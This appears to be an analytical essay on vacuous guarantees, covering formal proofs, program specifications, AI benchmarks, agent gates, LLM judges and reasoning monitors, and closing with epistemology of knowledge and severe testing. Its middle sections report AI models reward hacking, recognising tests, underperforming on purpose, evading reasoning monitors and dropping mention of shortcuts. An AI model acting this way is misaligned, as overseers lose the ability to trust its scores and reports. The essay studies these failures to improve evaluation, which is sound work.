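No such sequence exists, because a list of the zeros in order of increasing real part would have to begin with the smallest real part, and there is no smallest. By the library's formulas, the first zero is near 1.7 + 0.3i and the hundredth is near 20 + 0.07i, so the imaginary parts shrink towards zero. By the function's symmetry, y + ix is a zero whenever x + iy is, so there must be a zero near 0.07 + 20i, and others with even smaller real parts.

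A language model compared the Lean statement with the library's entry and rated it faithful. A second model translated the statement back into English without seeing the comments in the code, and a judge found that this translation also matched the entry. Lean accepted the proof, and of all the methods in the study, only the vacuity check flagged the statement. This is unsurprising, since Mei and Douglas designed the check to catch such cases after finding the contradiction in a review of the proof.

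The library orders the zeros by absolute value and the Lean version orders them by real part, a visible difference that the reviewers missed. But correcting the ordering alone would not have repaired the theorem. The zeros x + iy and y + ix have the same absolute value, so a list that includes both cannot be strictly increasing in absolute value either. A reviewer who only compared the wording could have approved a second vacuous version.

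The vacuity checks also produce many false alarms. Mei and Douglas ran them on three existing collections. Two of these had no finished proofs, so only the simple proof methods were possible there. Of 26 flagged statements that were treated as correct in the collections, experts found real defects in 5 and judged the other 21 to be false alarms. A true and useful statement can have a very short proof, such as when it follows directly from a definition.

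They tolerate false alarms to let fewer errors through. Their full method, which also includes language-model reviews and numerical tests, accepted 105 statements from their own project, of which 5 were wrong. A single review by GPT-5.5 accepted 178, of which 28 were wrong. But the full method flagged 45% of the correct statements, compared with 18% for GPT-5.5.

Replacing the conclusion can also miss a contradiction. The Fresnel theorem's conclusion consists of two statements, one about the real parts of the zeros and one about the imaginary parts. A proof could begin by separating these statements and then derive the same contradiction for each. An opaque conclusion can't be separated this way, so that proof would fail and the theorem would pass the check.

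### Finding something that meets the premises

The most direct evidence that premises are possible is an example that satisfies them, such as a run of the chip in which a request arrives. In advanced mathematics, constructing a formal example can be a large project. Daura Serrano, Gohr and colleagues faced this problem in *The LeBrun–Salamon Conjecture Is True in Dimensions up to 56* (2026), which proves that certain curved spaces, called positive quaternionic Kähler manifolds, all belong to a known family, the Wolf spaces, in up to 56 dimensions. They developed the proof with extensive help from language models.

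Their paper gives a conventional proof, which they checked themselves. As an additional check, they formalized the main part of the result in Lean. The formalization has about 240,000 lines and around 500 new definitions. It assumes up to 17 results from earlier papers as hypotheses, because Lean's library does not yet contain the geometry needed to prove them.

Daura Serrano and colleagues call vacuity the most important failure that successful compilation cannot rule out. The theorem could be vacuous because the definitions are so restrictive that no space satisfies them, or because one of the assumed results is false as written in Lean, which would make the theorem's hypotheses impossible to satisfy.

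As one precaution, they gave a GPT-6 Astra agent several hours to attack the formalization when it still had 48 assumed results. The agent had to either prove the conjecture in the next dimension, which they believed was out of reach, or find a counterexample to one of the assumptions. If the assumptions had contradicted each other, the agent could in principle have proved anything, including that conjecture. It did not prove the conjecture, but it found that two of the assumptions were wrong. One accurately reproduced an incorrect statement from the literature, and the other was a mistranslation.

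They corrected both errors and then proved most of the assumed results in Lean, leaving 17 unproved. They checked the main statements and some of the assumptions by hand. They also modelled the formal proof on ordinary written arguments, expecting it to diverge from them if the definitions were badly wrong. An automated comparison with the manuscript found small errors in the manuscript, which would be surprising if the formal theory were vacuous.

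They acknowledge that all this evidence is indirect. An agent may fail to find a contradiction that exists, and neither of the wrong assumptions here would have been easy to turn into a formal contradiction, so an attempt to prove too strong a theorem could have missed both. Proving an assumption from the others is also weaker evidence than it appears, because if the others were contradictory, they would imply it even if it were false.

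The formalization lacks a Wolf space constructed in Lean, with a proof that it satisfies the definitions. Mathematicians already know that Wolf spaces exist, so the only question is whether the Lean definitions include them. Daura Serrano and colleagues consider this construction more important than further reducing the number of assumed results. It would show that the definitions can be satisfied, but one of the assumed results could still be false.

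Impossible premises are acceptable in a proof by contradiction. One step of the conventional proof concerns a counterexample to the conjecture in the smallest possible dimension. The finished theorem implies that there is no such counterexample in up to 56 dimensions, so in those dimensions the step applies to nothing. Nobody reads that step as a claim about real spaces, but readers do expect the final theorem to apply to something.

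### Specifications that accept wrong outputs

A program's specification usually consists of a precondition, which describes the valid inputs, and a postcondition, which describes the correct outputs for each of them. A verifier proves that for every input that meets the precondition, the program's output meets the postcondition. If no input can meet the precondition, every program passes vacuously. A less extreme fault is a postcondition that rules out only some wrong outputs.

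In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to write specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. One problem is to pair up all the whole numbers in a given range so that the two numbers in each pair have no common factor greater than 1. For the range 3 to 6, (3, 4) and (5, 6) is a correct answer.

GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a postcondition that required each number to appear once and no pair to contain two even numbers. The second requirement is necessary for the pairs to be coprime, since even numbers share the factor 2, but it is not sufficient. The postcondition accepted the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 6), although 3 and 6 are both divisible by 3. A verifier could therefore certify a program that gives this wrong answer.

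This postcondition still excludes many wrong answers, but one written by Kimi K2.6 excluded far fewer. The problem gives a list of stick lengths and asks for four sticks that form a rectangle with the smallest possible value of perimeter² / area. The postcondition checked only that the four reported lengths formed two equal pairs. For sticks of length 1, 1, 10,000 and 10,000, it accepted the answer "12, 12, 1, 1" and also "0, 0, 0, 0". A null procedure that printed four zeros for every list would meet this specification.

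Agarwal and colleagues found these faults by running the specifications on actual cases. A good specification must accept valid inputs and correct outputs, and reject invalid inputs and wrong outputs. Both kinds of test are necessary, because a specification that accepts everything would pass the first kind, and one that rejects everything would pass the second. Many of the cases to reject came from Codeforces "hacks", in which competitors devise inputs to break each other's programs.

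GPT-5.3-Codex had a success rate of 77% with only the first kind and 58% once the second kind was added. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell from 82% to 78%. Even these lower figures may be too high, since a finite set of tests cannot reveal every fault.

Asking a language model to review the specifications was less reliable. When GPT-5.3-Codex reviewed its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that had failed a test. The model wrote a correct program for 153 of the 187 problems where it had written a faulty specification and the researchers could compare the two tasks, so the faults did not usually arise because the programming problem was too hard for it.

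Whether a specification is too weak also depends on its purpose and context. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) gives the example of a rule that all requests to a payment service must be authenticated. One formal version accepts any valid credentials, while a stricter one requires certificates from both sides and a signed token that authorizes payments. If the service must follow card-industry rules that require proof of payment-specific authorization, enforcing the first version would let violations through.

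Their method arranges candidate versions by logical strength. Starting with the strictest, they ask a language model whether the extra cases that the next, weaker version allows are acceptable. Experts reviewed 20 security properties from Amazon's cloud service, and the method chose a sufficiently strict version for all of them. For a quarter of the properties, a majority vote among the candidates gave a version that was too weak.

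If strictness were the only goal, a rule that no system can meet would suffice, because it never lets a violation through. Acar and Goldweber therefore look for the weakest version that is still strict enough. When they removed the ordering and asked the same language model about each candidate separately, it chose a version that was too weak in 25% of cases and rejected every candidate in another 30%.

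## Model evaluations passed for incidental reasons

Nobody has a complete formal specification of good behaviour for a general-purpose AI model, so developers mostly test models instead of proving theorems about them. In an evaluation, a model attempts a set of tasks and a grader, which may be a program, a person or another model, marks the results. A model that passes 60 of 100 tasks scores 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus 10 percentage points.

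The error bar on a 100-task evaluation shows how much the score might have changed if the evaluators had drawn another 100 tasks from the same source and used the same grader. It doesn't account for a faulty grader, or for differences between the tasks and the work people will give the model. The evaluation therefore certifies only a pass rate on tasks of this kind under this grader, while users usually want to know whether the model can do a job or will behave safely when they use it.

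### What a clean record shows

Evaluators sometimes run a safety test many times and see no failures. If the model fails on a share p of inputs, the probability that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%. For 300 tests,

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%.

If a model passes n tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Thirty tests without a failure give a bound of about 10%, and 3,000 give 0.1%. The calculation assumes that each test is drawn independently from the inputs the bound is meant to describe.

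Even a true bound of 1% on the failure rate may not be reassuring. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests without a failure, but if people use it a million times a day, it will fail about 10,000 times a day.

A rate of zero means little without the number of tests. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026) reports a 0% rate of successful cheating and a 0.4% rate of attempted cheating for the Google model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks. If the 0.4% is a share of runs, there must have been at least 223 runs, because one attempt in fewer would round to 0.5% or more. No successes in 223 independent runs would give an upper bound of 1.3% on the true rate of successful cheating.

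AI agents sometimes pass a check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. The security startup Gray Swan measured how often this happens. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both had rates of 4.1%, and several other developers' models were above 10%.

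One failure in 25 would be 4%, so Gray Swan presumably ran each scenario several times. The extra runs give a more precise failure rate for those 25 situations but don't show what the model would do in others. If each scenario counts as one draw from all the situations in which an agent could cheat, the upper bound on the failure rate would still be 11% even if the model passed all 25.

### When the model recognises the test

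Suppose a model passes all 300 tests because it detects that it is being tested. The 1% bound on its failure rate still holds for inputs from the same source as the tests, since the model would detect those too. But the bound does not apply to ordinary use, where the inputs show no sign of a test.

A model may also recognise only some of the tests. Let r be the share it recognises, and suppose it never fails those. Let h be its failure rate on the rest, which is also its failure rate in ordinary use. Its failure rate over all tests is then (1 − r) × h, so a 1% bound on that rate gives

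h ≤ 1% / (1 − r).

If the model recognises half the tests, its failure rate in ordinary use could be 2%. If it recognises 90%, the rate could be 10%, and if it recognises 99%, the bound allows any rate. The formula has the same form as the one for filtered answers, where empty answers counted as successes.

In the worst case, a model passes a test only because it recognises that it is being tested. But a model may also recognise a test and behave exactly as it would have anyway, so frequent recognition weakens the evidence from a clean record without showing that the model behaves badly elsewhere.

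A model that recognised a test of dangerous abilities could also do badly on purpose, producing the low score that evaluators find reassuring. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on the report, that evaluation awareness had become much higher, but he found it unclear how much this affected the results, with evidence in both directions.

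He also quotes Argon reasoning that it must not hijack a compiler, the program that turns source code into software, because it would become "a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". A model with only this reason to behave well would have no reason to hold back when it believed nobody would write about the result. One remark doesn't show that this was Argon's only reason, but a grader who recorded only that the compiler was intact would not know to ask whether it had another.

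Counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions a test gives only a lower limit on how often the model recognizes one, because it may notice a test without writing that down. According to thezvi, Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, although doing so reduces its performance on hard tasks.

### Agents that pass by doing nothing

A model can pass a test without recognising it as one if the grader accepts empty work. τ-bench, which measures how well AI agents handle customer service, had this flaw. In its airline section, a simulated customer makes a request, and the agent can look up and alter bookings. Some requests are deliberately impossible. If a customer wants to change a non-refundable ticket, a competent agent looks up the ticket, checks the rules and refuses. An agent that does nothing also leaves the ticket unchanged, and the benchmark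 counted both as successes.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of a benchmark's airline tasks. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a capable model when the benchmark appeared, passed 35%. The empty agent would score 38% on every run, so repeating the test would only make the score look more reliable.

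The GPT-4o agent may still have some skill despite this comparison. It may have passed tasks that required real changes to bookings and failed some of the impossible ones by making changes it should have refused, but the total score doesn't show whether it did. Passing a task that an empty agent fails is much better evidence of skill than passing one that an empty agent also passes.

Zhu and colleagues distinguish two conditions for a sound benchmark. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent has completed the task. They classify the fault in τ-bench as a failure of task validity, because an agent could complete some tasks without knowing anything about airline tickets.

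UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist* announces a patch that prevents a do-nothing agent from scoring as high as 38%. The original benchmark's owners have not made a similar fix. According to the software company Future AGI, the original's repository now opens with a notice that its tasks are not updated and directs readers to a successor for the latest fixed tasks.

Other faults complicate scores on the original version. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for it, 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known problems in grading or specification. A second Princeton page describes a cleaned version with the other 26 tasks. The faults listed there include wrong answer keys and requests for past dates, but not tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing. Users of the cleaned version would therefore still need to find out how a do-nothing agent scores on it.

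Zhu and colleagues report that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a collection of freelance programming jobs, without completing any of them. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, seven had flaws in task validity and seven had flaws in outcome validity.

KernelBench tests programs written for graphics chips by comparing their output with the correct output on randomly generated inputs. These programs often compute a function called ReLU, which returns positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. If all the random inputs are negative, a program that always returns zero will pass, however many inputs the grader tries. Zhu and colleagues found that incomplete testing of this general kind inflated agents' success rates on KernelBench by 31 percentage points.

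They also describe an earlier finding that KernelBench left the correct answers in the chip's memory, where an agent's program could read them. A program that did this would produce correct output on every test input, including positive numbers, but would be useless to anyone who didn't already have the answers.

Graders can also be too strict. In other cited research, unstated assumptions about answer format made performance look 5.3% worse than it was. A benchmark's total score may therefore combine tasks that are too easy to pass with tasks that a capable agent can't pass, as happened in the collections of formal mathematics problems.

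### Gates that accept missing work

Similar checks are used outside benchmarks. When an AI agent works through a long job, the surrounding software has to determine when each step is finished. Many systems accept the agent's own report. A safer design uses a gate, a separate check that the agent can't alter, and has the agent retry any step that fails it.

*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) studied gates that are vacuous in the sense used in model checking. For example, a gate that looks for errors in a file finds none if the file is missing, so an agent can finish the step at the first attempt by deleting the file.

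Researchers examined 57 loops from their own catalogue of 69, each made up of an agent, a gate and a limit on attempts, and found that 47 of the 57 gates were vacuous. The catalogue had already been reviewed and released, and the gates had looked sound to the reviewers. The researchers warn that the number describes their own gates and is not an estimate for agent software in general.

One gate was meant to catch invented legal citations by comparing citations with a list of real cases, but it also used that list to decide which text looked like a citation. An invented case in an unknown series of law reports didn't match any pattern from the list, so the gate never checked it, found nothing to reject, and accepted the document.

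After repairing the gates, Bhardwaj and colleagues tested them on mutants, copies of acceptable work that they had damaged on purpose. The gates accepted none of 209 mutants, which gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the false acceptance rate by the formula they used (3/n would give 1.4%). The researchers then damaged the work in new ways without changing the gates, which accepted 23.3% of the new mutants.

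The first result was calculated correctly, but the researchers had used the same collection of mutants to find the faults they repaired, so by then the gates could catch every kind of damage in it. The 1.8% bound applied to damage like that in the collection, and the new damage was different. The researchers present the 23.3% as evidence that the earlier zero came from an exhausted collection of tests, not from good gates.

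Letting an agent retry makes an unreliable gate more likely to accept a bad attempt. Suppose the gate has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting each bad attempt, independently of the others. If an agent makes ten bad attempts, the chance that the gate accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The software stops at the first accepted attempt and records the step as finished.

Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish vacuity from a fault they call self-attestation, in which a check uses a value supplied by the thing being checked. In one of their own examples, the record of which gate had run came from the gate itself. Requiring a file to exist fixes many vacuous checks but wouldn't help here, because nothing was missing. The check needs a value from a source that the thing being checked can't control.

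One system uses an AI model to judge work when no fixed rule can capture the requirement. It accepts the work only if both an ordinary gate and the model approve it. Adding the model can't let more bad work through, because it can only remove acceptances, but it may reject more good work. How much bad work the model catches depends on what it actually checks.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

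An AI judge can reject a faulty answer without having found the fault. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tests whether AI judges notice when an answer cites a document that a newer one has replaced. The test uses internet technical standards, whose publisher keeps an exact record of replacements. Each question asks which document specifies a given subject on a given date.

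Suppose a standard published in 2001 gave way to a new one in 2008. A faulty answer cites the 2001 standard for a question about 2015. A judge could catch this fault by objecting to every old document, so the researchers matched each of 48 faulty answers with three correct ones:

- a control, which cites the new standard for the same date
- a date control, which cites the old standard for a date before the new one existed
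- a decoy, which cites a different old standard that a newer document updated without replacing it.

The date control differs from the faulty answer only in the date, so a judge that flags both has not compared the dates. The decoy is meant to catch judges that flag an answer whenever a newer document on the same subject exists.

In a pilot, an older open model, Qwen 2.5 32B, caught 42 of the 48 faulty answers, and much stronger judges caught about as many. But it also rejected 43 of the 48 date controls, on the grounds that the document had been replaced or not yet published, so it was no better than a judge that rejects old citations regardless of the date. Adding two worked examples to the instructions reduced its false alarms on the date controls to 5.

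Shah and colleagues also required each judge to choose a reason for every objection from a fixed list, which included "replaced", "content error" and "unsupported". They counted a fault as caught only if the judge named the cited document and said it had been replaced. In the pilot, Gemini 3.1 Pro saw only the citation, not the text of either document. It objected to all 24 faulty answers but gave the right reason for 11. Its score would be 100% if any objection counted, but is 46% when the reason has to be right.

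The difference almost disappeared in the main study when the judges could read the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. Gemini objected to 43 of the 48 faulty answers and gave the right reason every time. GPT-5.5 did the same for 46, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave the right reason for 37 of the 38 it objected to. So the pilot result shows what can happen when a judge has too little evidence, but it is not a general rate for AI judges.

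Scoring objections by the reason given still mattered for the correct answers, which served as controls. Gemini objected to 22 of the 48 controls, but never said that the cited document had been replaced or was not yet published. Someone who counted every objection would wrongly conclude that Gemini often mistook current documents for outdated ones.

#### A record that does the judge's work

Developers often give a judge a record of which documents are still in force. When Shah and colleagues supplied a correct record, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude caught all 48 faults, and the smaller Gemma 4 26B caught 47. A simple program that looks up each document in the record would also have caught all 48, so a near-perfect score with the record supplied is no evidence that a judge can work out from the documents whether one has replaced the other.

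The researchers removed half the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 outdated documents as still in force. The judges could still read both each outdated document and its replacement.

| Judge | Both documents, no record | With the incomplete record | With a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
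| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

*Faults caught for the right reason, out of the 24 missing from the record.*

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record, and most of the missed faults passed without comment. The same thing happened when the researchers removed a different random half, and when the record said only that no replacement was recorded, which was true.

The judges may have been behaving reasonably, since nobody had told them the record was incomplete. A warning restored most of the lost catches for three of the four judges, but it also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 had rejected no decoys when it had the record before the warning, and it rejected 8 of 48 after the warning, the same number as with no record. Shah and colleagues suggest that the judges went back to relying on the documents instead of weighing them against the record.

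The decoys are an imperfect control because a new standard that replaces an old one usually repeats much of the old abstract, while one that only updates it usually doesn't. The researchers noticed this difference only after the tests. The judges may have identified many replacements because the two abstracts looked alike. Relying on that similarity works well for internet standards but might fail for contracts, where an amendment can look nothing like the agreement it changes. The judges were also older models than the best now available, so the scores will probably become outdated before the method does.

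#### Agreement with oneself

Some systems ask the model that produced an answer to check it. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) measured how often ten models agreed with themselves on 491 concepts, such as Bayes' rule or a heart attack. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then answers the rewritten question. In another, it gives an example of a concept, then judges whether the example is valid.

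A more consistent model is not necessarily more reliable. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared models' consistency with how often each model repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after adjustment for performance on ordinary benchmarks.

A possible explanation is that a model with a firm misconception relies on it both when answering and when checking, so the answer passes the check because of the mistake. The result is a correlation among ten models in one medical collection, so it doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes. But it is a reason not to treat a model's approval of its own work as evidence that the work is right.

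### Fewer reported shortcuts

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use other programs to monitor this reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. If a model writes that it will alter a test instead of repairing the code, the monitor can count that as a shortcut. The count depends on how often the model takes shortcuts and how often it mentions them.

Training can change what a model writes in its reasoning without changing what it does. If a developer penalises a model for taking shortcuts, and the penalty also applies to what the model writes in its reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

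In the invented figures below, the model takes 100 shortcuts on a set of tasks before the penalty and 56 on the same tasks afterwards.

| | Openly discussed | Not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| After | 36 | 20 | 56 |

*Illustrative numbers of shortcuts, not measurements.*

The number of openly discussed shortcuts falls by 60%, but the total falls by only 44%, and the number that a monitor reading the reasoning would miss doubles. Counting only the openly discussed ones would overestimate the improvement.

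A monitored rate can mislead in the same way as a formal guarantee when training acts directly on the signal that the monitor uses. To find shortcuts that the model didn't mention, the developer would have to look for evidence outside the model's account of what it was doing.

Developers can lose this signal even without penalising the reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments with open models that learned to take shortcuts during training. Some runs included a common penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour. The models in those runs still learned to take shortcuts, but their written reasoning described real attempts to solve the problem. A monitor that read only this reasoning would have found little evidence of the shortcuts.

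Google tries to preserve this signal. According to its safety report on Argon, as quoted by thezvi, the company avoids "training directly against our monitors" or using their output as a training signal. He thinks this kind of restraint has kept monitoring useful so far, but warns that training may still put indirect pressure on the reasoning.

The same question applies to Google's later results for Gemini 4 Carbon. Help Net Security reports that alerts about serious behaviour in conflict with instructions fell by almost 80% during coding work with Google's teams. Carbon may have misbehaved less often, or shown fewer signs of it to the monitors. Google's policy on training makes the first explanation more plausible, and Carbon also did better on tests that don't depend on those alerts, such as resisting malicious instructions hidden in material it reads. But the alerts alone can't show how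 much of the drop came from better behaviour.

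## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Carbon's alerts would have fallen whether it behaved better or only showed fewer signs of misbehaving. Assessing any certificate requires comparing how probable it is if the intended property holds with how probable it is if the property doesn't hold.

### The likelihood ratio

The ratio of these two probabilities is the certificate's likelihood ratio:

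P(certificate, if the property holds) / P(certificate, if it does not).

Multiplying the prior odds on the property by this ratio gives the updated odds. Barnes (2006), discussing the philosopher Sherri Roush's book *Tracking Truth*, calls the ratio a natural measure of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis.

Suppose a buyer thinks a product has a 50% chance of having some property, which is odds of 1 to 1. Seeing a certificate multiplies those odds by the ratio of how often the procedure issues one when the property holds to how often it issues one when the property doesn't. If it issues a certificate 95% of the time in both cases, the ratio is 1 and the buyer's estimate stays at 50%. If it issues one 95% of the time with the property and 5% of the time without it, the ratio is 19 and the estimate rises to 95%. If only one product in a hundred had the property, the same certificate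 would raise the probability from 1% to about 16%.

An employer who draws names from a hat gives every group the same expected selection rate, so the ratio between groups' expected rates is 1. An employer who reads every application and hires the same proportion of applicants from each group also has a selection-rate ratio of 1.

A guarantee often fixes only one of the two probabilities. Coverage, for example, is how often an interval includes the true value, and it doesn't limit how often the interval includes a false one. An ordinary 95% interval for a mean includes the true value 95% of the time and a value three standard errors from the truth about 15% of the time, a ratio of about 6. With Lumley's die, the interval includes true and false values equally often, so the ratio is 1.

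Many real certificates fall between these extremes. In the ImageNet test by Zargarbashi and colleagues, 44% of the photographs had a wrong label, and at least 14% had both a wrong label and a certificate. A wrongly labelled photograph therefore had at least a 32% chance of having a certificate (14/44). Even if every correctly labelled photograph had one, correctly labelled photographs would be at most about 3.1 times as likely to have a certificate as wrongly labelled ones. A certificate therefore raised the chance of a correct label from 56% to at most 80%.

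### True and justified by luck

Philosophers have studied a similar problem in the theory of knowledge. Several had defined knowledge as a true belief that the believer is justified in holding. *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) gave two counterexamples, in which someone has a justified true belief but not knowledge.

In one of Gettier's cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the person who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't realize either. His belief is true and he has good reasons for it, but it isn't knowledge, because those reasons are about Jones.

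Someone who relies on a guarantee can be in Smith's position. Suppose a customer believes that a model is safe because it passed 300 safety tests. The model recognised every test and would have passed even if it were unsafe, but it happens to behave well in ordinary use for an unrelated reason. The customer's belief is true and justified, but it depends on the false assumption that an unsafe model would have failed.

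The analogy with Gettier's cases applies to the customer's belief, not to the guarantee. A guarantee is a property of a procedure, and the procedure may meet it without any luck. Drawing names from a hat, for example, produces equal selection rates every time. Gettier's cases also require the belief to be true, whereas many users of a null procedure will believe something false, such as that the employer gave everyone's application the same attention.

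### Sensitivity

*Knowledge and Scepticism* (Nozick, 1988, abridged from a 1981 book) proposes a condition, which philosophers call sensitivity, that excludes such cases. It requires that a person who knows something would not have believed it if it had been false. Smith fails this test because he would have believed the same thing if his own pocket had been empty.

Nozick found that this condition wasn't enough. He imagined a person floating in a tank while operators stimulate his brain to make him believe, correctly, that he is in a tank. This belief is sensitive, because he would not have it if he were not in the tank. But the operators could just as easily have given him the opposite belief. Nozick therefore also required that the person would still believe the claim in slightly different situations where it was true. A belief that meets both conditions "tracks" the truth. Roush later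 restated these conditions as conditional probabilities, as Arló-Costa explains in a review of *Tracking Truth*.

By analogy, a guarantee tracks a property if the procedure would probably not have met the guarantee without the property. This condition corresponds to sensitivity, and a second condition is useful here too. Balaji's null procedure certifies solutions at random 10% of the time. It is therefore unlikely to certify a solution whose error rate is too high, but it is just as unlikely to certify one whose error rate is acceptable, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

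The test also has to hold the method fixed. In *Is Knowledge Safe?*, Baumann recalls Nozick's example of a grandmother who sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he had been ill, her family would have told her he was well, so she would have believed it anyway. She still knows he is well, because she can see him. For a certificate, the question is whether the same audit would have passed a bad employer, regardless of whether that employer would have found a more lenient auditor.

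#### Kripke's objections

The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that sensitivity leads to absurd results. *Toward Saving Nozick from Kripke*, by Adams and Clarke, retells one of his examples. Peg looks at a real red barn in a place where people can fake barns of any colour except red. If there were no red barn, she wouldn't believe there was one, so by this test she knows that she is looking at a red barn. But if there were no barn at all, she might be looking at a white fake and believe it was a barn. So by the same test she doesn't know that she is looking at a barn, although every red barn is a barn.

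Adams and Clarke reply that Peg's method is to recognise the look of a red barn, and that this method would never lead her to mistake a fake for a barn. To the objection that they define her method too narrowly just to rescue Nozick, they answer that even sticklebacks can detect a rival's red marking. Yablo (2013), reviewing Kripke's *Philosophical Troubles*, suggests instead that "Had it not been a red barn, I would have noticed" can mean that she would have noticed if it had not been red and also if it had not been a barn. On this reading Peg knows neither claim, which removes the absurdity, though Yablo adds that Kripke's other objections remain.

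The problem is less serious for certificates if their users work with probabilities. Evidence can have a higher likelihood ratio for "red barn" than for "barn", but whatever the evidence, a red barn is never more probable than a barn.

Kripke's example of a sloppy scientist is closer to the problem of guarantees. Steve gives patients a drug, they recover, and he concludes the drug works. He forgot to give anyone a placebo, but patients given one would not have recovered. His belief tracks the truth, yet Kripke held that Steve doesn't know the drug works, because his procedure was irrational. Adams and Clarke say he does know it and lacks only confirmation.

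A procedure can track a property even when its users have no evidence that it does. On τ-bench, an agent that did nothing served, in effect, as a control. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, which showed that many passes on those tasks were not evidence of skill.

#### Safety

Ernest Sosa argued in 1999 that sensitivity is too strict. In his example, someone drops a bag of rubbish down the chute of a tower block and believes it has reached the basement. He would still believe this if the bag had snagged on the way down, so his belief is not sensitive. But most people would say he knows where the bag is. Sosa proposed replacing sensitivity with safety. A belief is safe if the person would hold it only if it were true, which in practice means the person could not easily have held it falsely.

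Zalabardo (2017), in *Safety, sensitivity and differential support*, objects that a belief can be safe however foolishly someone arrives at it. In his example, Roger thinks that many organisations keep living human brains in vats, but he believes that MI6, the British intelligence service, does not, because a friend who works there as a cleaner told him so. The friend knows nothing about MI6's secrets and answers Roger's questions at random. Roger's belief is safe because a world in which MI6 keeps brains in vats is very unlike the actual one. But he doesn't know that it is true, because his friend might well have given the same answer if it were false.

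Certificates can be safe in Roger's way. If 99 out of 100 products are sound and an inspector stamps them all without looking, each stamp has a 99% chance of being right. The buyer can reasonably trust the products, as Sosa's resident can trust the chute, but only because so many of them are sound. The stamp adds nothing, since its likelihood ratio is 1. Sensitivity is therefore a better guide than safety to what a certificate contributes, even if safety turns out to be the better condition for knowledge. Zalabardo claims only that safety alone can't exclude every case that sensitivity excludes, not that sensitivity is better overall.

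*Knowledge, Evidence, and Naked Statistics* draws a related contrast with process reliabilism, the view that a belief's standing depends on whether the process behind it usually produces true beliefs. Lumley's die meets that standard but fails a tracking standard, because its intervals don't depend on the true value.

### Severe tests

Deborah Mayo's theory of severe testing applies a similar idea to statistics. Mayo (2024) starts from the principle that there is no evidence for a claim if nobody has done anything that would have exposed its flaws. *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025) requires that the data agree with the claim and would very probably have agreed with it less well if it were false. A good long-run error rate is necessary for a severe test but not sufficient.

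In her example, a scientist measures the temperature of a body of water 100 times. The average is 152 degrees Fahrenheit, with a standard error of 1. If the true mean were 150 or lower, the average would have been below 152 at least 98% of the time, so the claim that the mean is above 150 has passed a severe test. The severity is 84% for the claim that the mean is above 151 and only 16% for the claim that it is above 153. The same result can therefore be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for a slightly stronger one.

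Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers object that Mayo's calculation ignores the usual temperature. They find it unintuitive that the severity of "above 153" is 16% whether the usual temperature is 150 or 100. Mayo replies that if the usual temperature were 100, a reading of 152 would make her suspect the instrument. It would not be a reason to accept 153, because 153 looks good only compared with a much worse alternative.

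She makes the same point with an example of theirs. One white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, but it is hardly evidence that 90% of swans are white, since any other percentage above zero would also allow for it. The denominator of a likelihood ratio must therefore cover every way the property could be absent. If an agent passes tasks that a do-nothing agent fails, this rules out only one of those ways. The agent may still have found the answers in the computer's memory, as programs could on KernelBench. Covering the other possibilities requires judging how likely each one is, which Mayo's approach avoids.

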